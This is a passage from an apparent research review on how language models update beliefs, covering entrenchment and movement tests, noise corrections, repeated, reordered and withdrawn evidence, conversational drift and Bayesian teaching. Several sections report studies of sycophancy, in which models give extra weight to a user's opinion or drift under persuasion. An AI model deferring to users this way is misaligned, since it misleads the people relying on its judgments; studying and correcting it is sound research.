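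The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt in which a model reasoned alone. He et al. call this belief entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for Reddit opinions. If a belief of 50% stays unchanged, a slope of 0.10 moves a belief of 80% to 83% in one step. Many such steps could bring a model close to certainty without any new information.

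A prompt that told the models to consider that they might be wrong barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

These slopes are harder to interpret because of how He and colleagues measured beliefs. They had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and assign a probability to every step. They asked for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", including its belief before reading anything. The slopes may therefore partly measure how far one-sided text persuades GPT-4o. Two human raters agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on about 20 problems each), but the text could have persuaded them too. The model that wrote the reasoning might also have settled on its answer at the start and expressed it more firmly as it wrote,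 which would look like entrenchment even if its belief never changed.

He and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate when the slope was further from zero in either direction. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In forecasting, the score was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04, so these models were at best barely better than a constant 50%. When forecasts contain so little information, moving them away from 50% will usually make them worse, so the link between slope and accuracy may be weaker in models that forecast well. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate this link for the paper decisions.

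### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test that also uses the size of the changes. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the probability the reasoner assigns. Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

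For example, the probability that two coin tosses both land heads is 25% before the first toss, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%. The total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 5/16 in either case. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

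The table gives the same quantities for the four reasoners above, averaged over the source's two possible answers.

| Reasoner | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Evidence weight 2 | 0.069 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Evidence weight 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.009 | −0.005 |
| Prior weight 0.4 | 0.053 | −0.031 | 0.084 |

A positive difference indicates too much movement, but it doesn't show whether a person overweighted the evidence or underweighted the prior. Augenblick and Rabin show that overweighting the evidence leaves a person more certain than a Bayesian would be, while underweighting the prior leaves them less certain. Using this to tell the faults apart requires knowing what a Bayesian would have concluded, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

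A little algebra shows how the movement test relates to the regression. If the belief goes from p to p′, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (p′ − p)² − [p(1−p) − p′(1−p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The result is positive whenever a belief moves towards or past 50%, and negative whenever it moves away. Both tests therefore measure whether beliefs tend to move towards 50% or away from it.

The difference can't show an error in an update from a prior of 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero and the difference is zero wherever the belief goes next. For example, a model that jumps from 50% to 100% on a vague rumour has a movement of 0.25 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.25. The slope can't be calculated if every prior is 50%. The classic bookbag experiment with a single chip starts at 50%, so neither test could detect an error in it. This is another reason to use priors on both sides of 50%,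 or at least sequences long enough that later updates start from other beliefs.

The movement test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend applying the usual comparison of averages only when total movement is at least 3, which takes more than 170 steps at the worked case's 0.017 per step. A single sequence of beliefs can be enough to show too much movement if the swings are extreme. Starting from 50%, a rational reasoner has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, equivalent to about eleven swings of 50 points. But no single sequence can prove that someone moves too little, since the evidence may have been weak.

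### Betting and options markets

Augenblick and Rabin first applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. This is another reason to be cautious about taking a standard from forecasters, although averaging many people's forecasts may cancel some of the excess movement. On Betfair, a betting exchange, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal.

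That near equality came from two opposite errors that roughly cancelled out. In the paper that includes the card and basketball experiments, Augenblick and colleagues split the Betfair data, which covered about 260,000 games in five sports, by how much of the game had passed. Prices moved more than uncertainty fell early in a game, when events are weak evidence of who will win, and less than it fell near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when the fans in the experiment had switched.

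They found the same pattern in 955 sets of options on the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. Option prices imply probabilities for the future level of the index. Far from the expiry date, these probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. About ten trading days before expiry, uncertainty began to fall by more than the probabilities moved. Option prices also reflect attitudes to risk, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

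The earlier advice to report updates separately for each strength of evidence therefore applies to these tests too, but the updates must be grouped by something known beforehand, such as the stage of the conversation. Grouping them by how much uncertainty actually fell would create a false pattern, because even a rational reasoner's uncertainty sometimes rises by chance.

### How noise imitates over-reaction

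Suppose a reading of the prior comes out too high by chance. The next reading will probably be lower, so the belief appears to fall. If the reading comes out too low, the belief appears to rise. Random error therefore produces a negative slope even in a perfect Bayesian. If the errors in different readings are independent, the expected slope is

−(noise variance) / (variance of the true priors + noise variance)

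If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, this is −0.01/0.0725, or about −0.14, which is almost the slope of the reasoner who doubled the weight of the evidence. Noise can also hide entrenchment. With the same figures, a true slope of +0.10 would appear as −0.05.

Independent noise of this kind cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have made those slopes too small. But their judge read all the steps of a problem together, so its errors were probably similar from one step to the next and partly cancelled out when the changes between steps were calculated.

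Noise also adds twice its variance to movement at every step. The local Qwen3-8B in Jhang's experiment had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points per reading, which would add 0.014 per step, nearly as much as all the movement the worked case warrants. A standard deviation of 2 points would add only 0.0008. Augenblick and Rabin treat large random error as a fault worth detecting because, in their view, beliefs shouldn't change without reason. But it is better to separate random error from the model's response to evidence when the test is meant to measure that response.

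Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out corrections for both tests after Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed the problem while looking for bugs. For the slope, they replace the usual formula with

covariance of the change with the previous reading / covariance of the prior with the previous reading

The previous reading comes one step before the prior, so its error is unrelated to the errors in the change. In a test with only one update, an experimenter can get the same benefit by reading the prior twice, using one reading to calculate the change and the other in place of the previous reading.

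For movement, Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from consecutive changes. An error in one reading pushes the changes before and after it in opposite directions, so noise makes consecutive changes negatively correlated. They subtract the movement this correlation implies. If a model really does swing back and forth, the correction will also remove some of its over-reaction.

Both corrections were tested on 300 simulated runs of an exact Bayesian, with noise added to the readings of its beliefs. They changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

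### Agents that choose biochemical experiments

Akke and colleagues then used the corrected tests on five models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model searched for the best combination of ingredients, such as a ligand, a base and a solvent for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chose a small batch of experiments and received the results from published data. GPT-5 mini read the model's reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. The belief tests covered six datasets and more than 13,000 pieces of reasoning.

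All the models over-reacted to new results on every dataset, with negative slopes and too much movement. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The first results may be the most informative, so a large first change can be reasonable, but the direction was too predictable. The pattern remained when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with generic labels or unrelated words such as makes of car, so knowledge of chemistry doesn't explain it.

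Akke and colleagues gave their models data, while He and colleagues had theirs only reason, so their seemingly contradictory results could both be true. A model could become more convinced of its opinion by reasoning without new data and still give too much weight to the next result it receives.

The main doubt about the biochemistry result again concerns the judge. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs it extracted were clearly overconfident, but they could not tell whether the judge or the models were responsible. Their noise corrections assume that errors average out to zero, but exaggeration doesn't. For example, if a judge doubles every log-odds, an exact Bayesian who believes B with 67% probability will appear to hold 80%. After an answer from the 70%-accurate source, the average reading will fall to 73%, and the Bayesian will seem to over-react.

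To avoid relying on the judge alone, Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and got the same result. That helps, but by this measure a model that deliberately tries something new each round would also seem to keep abandoning its beliefs. Asking the models directly for probabilities, in copies of the conversation, would be a useful third check.

### When the evidence always misleads

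Both tests assume that evidence arrives as often as the reasoner's beliefs imply. Many sycophancy experiments deliberately break this assumption by having the user or source endorse a wrong answer every time.

An exact Bayesian who is told that a source is 70% accurate will fail both tests if the experimenter makes the source always wrong, even though its updating is correct. Its belief in the right answer always falls, from 60% to 39%, from 80% to 63% or from 95% to 89%, depending on the prior. With the 80% prior, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.10, more than three times the excess for the reasoner who doubled the evidence.

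The slope is even less reliable here, because its sign depends on which claim the experimenter records. With the three priors equally common, the slope is +0.41 if the claim is always the right answer, which looks like strong entrenchment. If it is the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the rest, the slope is −0.32, which looks like strong over-reaction.

The remedy is to make the source right as often as the prompt claims, including on questions where the model is wrong. The model's prior also has to be calibrated. If answers it gives 80% confidence are correct only 60% of the time, a source that really is 70% accurate will contradict the model more often than the prior implies, and the model's average confidence in those answers will fall to 78% even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

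## Repeated, reordered and withdrawn evidence

An experimenter can also compare a model's beliefs at two points in a long conversation, or across two slightly different versions of the same conversation. Repeating a claim should not change the model's belief, and the order of independent evidence should not affect where the belief ends up. If a source withdraws a claim, the belief should return to its earlier level, and conversation that contains no evidence should leave it unchanged. These checks don't require a reference posterior and, unlike tests of the martingale property, they still work when the source is always wrong.

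### Repeated claims

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50% and then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability should rise to 75%. If two more documents copy the report, the probability should stay at 75%, because once the report exists, the copies are equally likely whether or not the claim is true. A model that counts the report three times multiplies the odds by 27 and reaches 96%. Its log-odds rise by 3.30 when they should rise by 1.10, which gives an update ratio of 3.

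The experimenter can estimate how many times the model counted the evidence, without knowing the likelihood ratio, by dividing the total change in log-odds by the change after the first copy. The prompt has to make clear that the copies share a source, because three independent reports of the same strength would justify a probability of 96%.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested repetition in 13 open-weight models. Each model received two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The models generally chose a government agency's version over a newspaper's, and a newspaper's over that of a private person or social media user. Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and strengthened the users'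 side in three ways.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Version preferred afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In two tables from different users | 34 points | social media |
| In two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | social media |
| In one table attributed to two users | 6 points | government |

A duplicate table from the same user moved the models almost as far as a table from a second user. Adding a second user's name without repeating the table had little effect, so the models responded mainly to the amount of text. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would warrant a 30-point shift from a starting belief of 50%, but a duplicate has a ratio of 1 and warrants no shift.

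All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without reasoning. Reasoning might have helped them notice the duplicate. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually did not restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table was duplicated as the original model gave when it was not. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when a government agency and a social media user disagreed.

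### The order of the evidence

Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, so their order should not affect the total. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this indirectly in models that are now old, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin tosses and had it continue the sequence. The generated tosses contain no new information, so the average share of heads over many continuations should be the same early and late in the continuation. If it changes, the model's predictions must depend on the order of the tosses.

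When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Violations were more common when they generated 100. Falck and colleagues also found violations with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. They concluded that the models were not Bayesian. But long continuations are a harsh test, since a model with a 1% chance of deviating at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

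Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order affects predictions but argue that the important question is how much this reduces accuracy. They divide a model's average error into the error that remains after averaging its predictions over many orderings and the extra error from relying on a single ordering. For Qwen 2.5 7B after 256 coin tosses, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and an exact Bayesian was about 0.020 bits for single orderings and 0.002 bits for the average, so the model was nearly Bayesian only after averaging.

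The order of evidence can change a model's belief substantially even when the loss in bits is small. Suppose the correct posterior is 75%, and a model gives 70% with the evidence in one order and 80% in the other. The average is correct, and using either answer alone loses only about 0.01 bits. But the two answers differ by 0.54 in log-odds, about half of the 1.10 shift that a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 warrants. A user sees only one of the answers, so the average is a poor measure of how well the model updates in a single conversation.

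The effect of order varies with the task and the model. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B multiple-choice questions preceded by eight solved examples in 16 random orders. The probability of the correct answer had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across orders, and averaging the predictions reduced the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) by only 0.002. When Qwen answered factual questions from sets of 3 to 60 passages, averaging over orders reduced the log loss by 0.104 per token, equivalent to multiplying the probability of each correct token by 1.11. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction on these questions was only 0.010.

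Much of the effect of order comes from the numbers that encode each token's position in the text. When Chlon and colleagues changed these numbers so that every example had the same starting position, the variance due to order fell by a factor of about 21. The change also badly hurt performance on a task in which the first example had a special meaning.

The order of evidence can carry information outside the laboratory too, for example when a later news story corrects an earlier one. The experimenter should therefore tell the model that the order is arbitrary, try several orders, and report the spread of the final beliefs in log-odds. A related check is to divide the same evidence differently among messages, as Samanta and colleagues did with coin tosses.

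### Withdrawn evidence

Suppose the report that raised the model's belief from 50% to 75% turns out to be about a different company. The belief should return to 50%. The share of the update that the model keeps is

(log-odds after withdrawal − log-odds before the report) / (log-odds after the report − log-odds before the report)

The correct share of the update to keep is 0, and a share of 1 means the withdrawal had no effect. A model whose confidence falls only to 60% has kept 37% of the update. The withdrawal has to remove all the support the report gave. Telling the model "Please ignore that report" does not do this, because the report might still be accurate.

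Existing tests of withdrawal mostly use logic puzzles and score each belief as kept or dropped. *AGM-Bench*, a benchmark from 2026, is based on the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of statements and lists conditions that a rational change to the set should meet. The condition called Success requires the reasoner to believe the new statement afterwards. Inclusion allows the reasoner to add only the new statement and whatever follows from combining it with the old beliefs. Other conditions require the reasoner to keep beliefs that the new statement does not contradict. According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), the guiding principle is to change the beliefs as little as possible.

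The benchmark has 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they often violated Inclusion and gave up unrelated beliefs. Over several revisions, they kept information that had been retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series of revisions.

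A high score on Success is not necessarily good. The AGM theory assumes that the reasoner should accept whatever it is told, so a model that adopts every false claim a user makes satisfies Success perfectly. *From Doyle to AGM* describes later versions of the theory that relax this requirement. It also notes that the original conditions do not constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones, which is why AGM-Bench adds conditions for repeated revision.

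The theory specifies which beliefs should change, but not by how much. *Belief Revision: A Critique* points out that a revision returns only a new set of beliefs, not a new ranking of them. If a statement counts as believed whenever its probability is above 50%, a model that goes from 50% to 75% on a piece of evidence, then down to 51% when the evidence is withdrawn, still believes the statement, even though it has reversed 96% of the update.

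The experimenter can also measure the size of belief changes by recording the probability the model assigns to each statement before the evidence, after it and after its withdrawal. For statements that depended on the evidence, the measure is the share of the update that remains after the withdrawal. For unrelated statements, it is the raw change in log-odds, which should be zero at both steps.

Belief-R, an earlier benchmark introduced in *Belief Revision* (Wilie and colleagues, 2024), adds premises instead of withdrawing them. Suppose a model learns that Anna goes to the library whenever she has an essay to write, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will go. If it then learns that she can go only when the library is open, the conclusion is no longer certain. Other added premises leave a conclusion intact, so a model cannot do well by always changing its answer. Wilie and colleagues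 tested about 30 models, which generally did poorly. According to Sokol and colleagues' summary of the results, even large models performed close to chance, sometimes changing their answers too readily and sometimes failing to change them when they should.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small edits to the premises of logic problems and finds different faults in different small models. Some kept the old answer, and others switched to "uncertain". One group revised mostly correctly but sometimes changed an answer it should have kept. These faults correspond respectively to under-updating, a loss of confidence and over-updating, and a single accuracy score would not distinguish them.

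### Conversation without evidence

A model's belief can drift even when the only new text is its own answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B the same multiple-choice question many times, with the earlier answers visible. Each answer is sampled from the model's own probabilities and adds no information about the question. Those probabilities can move by chance in a single sequence of answers, but their average over many sequences should stay flat. In an example with Llama, the average shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

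Giving the model a few answers it had produced in separate conversations reduced the early drift, and so did training it to match its early predictions to its later ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that past answers stabilise the model's later predictions by showing it how uncertain it is.

Stability did not make the answers correct. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama's accuracy was 50% with the long sequences, compared with 78% when it answered once in the usual way. Using five answers from separate conversations also gave 78%. Kim and colleagues found that reducing drift did not always improve calibration either. The early drift is another reason to ask repeated questions in separate copies of the conversation when measuring an update.

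In longer conversations, it is harder to tell drift from a response to evidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recorded models' positions before and after several activities. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 55% of its positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 25%. GPT-5 also moved by an average of 29 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, so most of its changes were probably not narrow reversals. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers to political questions after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, and 11% after doing its own web research.

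The debates contained arguments and the books contained facts, so some of this change may have been warranted. To find out how much came from specific information, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. The shifts did not consistently shrink, so the researchers attributed them mainly to the broader framing of the text. This result is suggestive, but each condition covered only three texts and ten questions, and a political book with those sentences removed can still support a general outlook that bears on every question.

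A better control would use equally long texts on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, because these give the model no reason to change its answers. The experimenter should also ask the questions twice with nothing in between, to see how many answers change by chance.

In the guessing game of Luo and colleagues, the warranted change was clearly zero, because the model only had to keep the item it had secretly chosen. Reasoning did not reliably help. It raised the share of turns on which DeepSeek V3.1 changed its choice from 38% to 54% when the items were numbers, but lowered it from 38% to 27% when they were things such as animals.

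### Gradual and sudden changes

A belief can build up steadily for a long time before any answer changes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered questions as a particular personality would, for example a narcissist. They then read the probability that the model's next yes-or-no answer would fit that personality. Their equation for the effect of N examples is

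log-odds after N examples = starting log-odds + c × N^(1−α)

where c is the strength of the first example and α determines how quickly later examples lose influence. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount, as it should for a Bayesian who receives independent evidence of constant strength. The fitted models added less with each example. The table uses invented values: starting log-odds of −6, a c of 1 and an α of 0.5.

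| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

After 16 examples, the log-odds have moved two thirds of the way to the point where the answer changes, but the probability is still only 12%. An experimenter who counted changed answers would see no effect yet. The equation also predicts that the answer changes after (−starting log-odds / c)^(1/(1−α)) examples, which is 36 here. On held-out data, the equation's predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the observed ones.

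It may be correct for later examples to have less influence. In the table, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05. That would be far too little if the examples were independent evidence, but examples from a single conversation may largely repeat one another. The "belief" here is also about how the model should answer, and it may not behave like a belief about a fact.

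Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over many prompts, so the curve could be smooth even if every conversation jumped from 0% to 100%, each at a different point. The timing of the change can also depend on what the experimenter measures. In the persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues, models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of tools and actions continued to change as the conversation grew longer. Measuring both after every round, and plotting each conversation separately in log-odds, would show whether a belief moved gradually or jumped.

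## Training models to update by the right amount

Researchers have trained models to update better by having them imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, rewarding them for agreeing with the posterior their own probabilities imply, or scoring their probabilities once the outcome is known. Imitation works only when a program can compute the posterior, and scoring requires known outcomes, but rewarding agreement requires only the model's own answers.

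### Imitating an exact Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested imitation on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 624 possible users with at least one preference.

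The standard of comparison is the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. The table shows how often the Bayesian Assistant, several untrained models and human participants picked the user's preferred flight from new sets of three. Random guessing would pick it 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
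|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, learned little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B was still at 37% after 30 rounds, and asking it to reason step by step did not help. The 720 human participants improved significantly over the five rounds but also finished far below the Bayesian Assistant.

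Poor updating was only part of Gemma's problem. Gemma picked the right flight only 38% of the time even when the prompt described the preferences that the Bayesian Assistant had inferred. When Qiu and colleagues instead asked Gemma what the user preferred and had a program choose flights based on Gemma's answers, accuracy was 48%. Gemma had therefore inferred something about the user's preferences that it did not use in its recommendations.

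Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 conversations. In one version of these conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, about 40% of which were wrong. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, including on two tasks the training did not cover.

| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
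|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
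| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 59% | 69% |

### Why uncertain guesses can teach more than right answers

Early in a conversation, the evidence does not determine which flight the user wants. Suppose it gives the three flights probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the first flight every time it sees this evidence. The first flight is the correct answer in only 60% of such conversations, so a model trained on correct answers receives conflicting examples. With unlimited data, it would learn the three probabilities, and its top choice would match the Bayesian Assistant's. With only a few thousand conversations, it has to distinguish the underlying probabilities from random variation, which is probably why it learns less than a model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations.

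Two controls suggest that the quality of the guesses matters. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40% of them with random wrong ones. Accuracy reached only 45%, so mistakes alone do not help. They also varied the prior that the Bayesian Assistant started from, and Gemma reached 71% with its own stated prior and 66% with an opposite one. A prior that matches the simulated users helps, but it accounts for only a small part of the gain.

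Imitating only the Bayesian Assistant's best guess can teach a model to update too much. If the Assistant gives the first flight a 60% probability, the training examples show only that it chose that flight, so a model that copies it perfectly will give the flight a probability near 100%. Training on the Assistant's full probability distribution would avoid this.

### How far the skill transferred

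The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but price is the only feature they share. The Bayesian Assistant reaches 81% on it too, so Gemma's 66% after Bayesian teaching reflects substantial but incomplete transfer. The web shopping task uses descriptions of real products and users who want, for example, a machine-washable shirt. An exact Bayesian model would be hard to write for this task, so Qiu and colleagues compared the models with versions trained directly on shopping, which reached 81% to 84%. For Qwen, training on correct flight choices produced nearly all of the gain in shopping, so much of what transferred there may have been practice at using feedback.

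The models also made recommendations for 500 people who chose flights for themselves. These people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences, which lowered the accuracy of all the systems. The models trained with Bayesian teaching did better than the Bayesian Assistant here, probably because it calculates likelihoods as if users never choose carelessly. Exact calculations from a wrong likelihood are still poor training data, although the trained models were less rigid than the program they copied.

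Accuracy in choosing flights does not show whether a model's stated probabilities changed by the right amount. After Bayesian teaching, a program using Gemma's stated beliefs about the user chose the right flight 72% of the time. A program using Qwen's stated beliefs was right 36% of the time, barely above chance, even though Qwen's own recommendations were right 68% of the time. Training Gemma only to state the user's most likely preferences gave 79% accuracy from its stated beliefs but 55% from its recommendations. Training it on both tasks gave 79% from stated beliefs and 78% from recommendations. A trainer who wants good probabilities and good decisions should therefore train both.

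### What Bayesian teaching changes inside the model

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's choices without estimating the user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates inside the versions of Gemma that Qiu and colleagues had trained. By "beliefs" they mean these internal estimates, not the probabilities in a model's outputs.

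The first analysis used probes, simple linear formulas trained to predict the Bayesian Assistant's posterior from a model's internal activations. The probes worked best on the model with Bayesian teaching, where their predictions had a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.35 from the correct posterior, compared with 0.45 for the model trained on correct answers. The original model's activations showed no sign of the posterior. The probes also recovered the size of the latest update, with a correlation of 0.59 after Bayesian teaching and 0.53 after training on correct answers.

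Information in the activations may have no effect on the output, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the activations. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended this average into the activations in a new conversation. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new preference should change it and stayed the same when it should not. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77 and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Blending in random activations of the same size had almost no effect.

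The same method allowed them to exchange estimates between the two models.

| Model that makes the recommendation | Own estimates | The other model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Correct answers | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The estimates from Bayesian teaching improved the other model, so they contain better information. But they did not raise it to 0.77, so the two models also differ in how they use an estimate. A further test by Tsvilodub and colleagues supports this. They decoded each model's estimates and had a program use them to choose flights. With the estimates from the model trained by Bayesian teaching, the program agreed with the Bayesian Assistant in 86% of cases, while the model's own recommendations agreed in 84%. With the estimates from the model trained on correct answers, the program agreed in 78% of cases and the model in only 69%, which suggests that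 this model did not fully use the information in its estimates.

The model trained with Bayesian teaching does not seem to carry a posterior from one round to the next, and probably relies mostly on rereading the whole history. Its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell to 56% when the researchers restricted its attention so that information could pass only from round to round, and to 68% when it could gather information from all the rounds only at the end. The order of the earlier rounds did not affect its accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires. But its probabilities for the three flights were more extreme than the Bayesian Assistant's, as expected from a model trained to imitate best guesses.

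### Teaching a model to write down its posterior

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a later approach that includes the posterior in the training text. An 8-billion-parameter student model learned from a Bayesian teacher to state a probability distribution over what its negotiating partner wants. The student kept much of the teacher's accuracy and was better calibrated than a prompted model that used five times as much computation. It states a posterior at every turn, so a tester can compare each one with the teacher's. However, the student's actions followed its stated posterior less closely than the teacher's actions followed the teacher's posterior, so the stated probabilities are an incomplete guide to the student's behaviour.

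*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) used a teacher that also chooses the most informative question. When the student had to compute a decision from what it had learned, writing down its belief closed most of the gap between student and teacher. A more exact teacher did not necessarily produce a better student, but a Bayesian teacher produced better students than a language model with 70 billion parameters did.

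### Rewarding agreement with the model's own probabilities

No exact teacher is available for most ordinary evidence, so Atwell and colleagues instead used the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. They tried two methods on Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in their BASIL study.

BayesSFT took the 200 cases from each of three tasks in which the model's neutral answer was closest to the implied posterior. It then trained the model to give that answer in the neutral, third-party and user versions of the prompt. BayesDPO showed the model two candidate posteriors and marked the one nearer the implied posterior as preferred. The training made preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

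Both methods significantly reduced the squared difference between the stated and implied posteriors. Their effects on deference were less consistent. The table shows how far an added opinion moved the model's log-odds, first with a single stated percentage and then with five repeated samples.

| Training | Third party's opinion, single answer | Extra effect of the user, single answer | Third party's opinion, five samples | Extra effect of the user, five samples |
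|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

BayesSFT removed most of the extra weight that the model gave an opinion for being the user's, as measured with single answers, but the model then gave much more weight to anyone's opinion. When measured with repeated samples, the total effect of a user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced the total effect with both ways of measuring, so it looks like the better method, though results from a model this small are weak evidence about larger ones. Both methods also train the model not to update on any opinion, even a well-informed speaker's.

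Atwell and colleagues' calibration method requires no training of the model. It first fits a rising step function that maps the model's priors to the observed frequencies of the outcomes. It then multiplies the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds:

calibrated posterior odds = stated posterior odds × (calibrated prior odds / stated prior odds)

This reduced the average difference from the implied posterior, but it does not change the update ratio, as the supplier case showed. The difference can shrink only because both posteriors move closer to 0%. If records show that the supplier's 10% prior should have been 5%, the calibrated posterior is 28% and the implied posterior is 17%, so the difference falls from 14 points to 11.

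Rewarding coherence also does not correct misjudged likelihoods, so this training can make a model's answers less accurate, as in the supplier case. It could also reward a model for answering 50% to both likelihood questions and never changing its mind, since those answers are consistent with each other. Atwell and colleagues prevent this by computing the targets from answers the model gave before training. A trainer who recomputes the targets during training would need to check the likelihoods against real frequencies.

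### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true posterior

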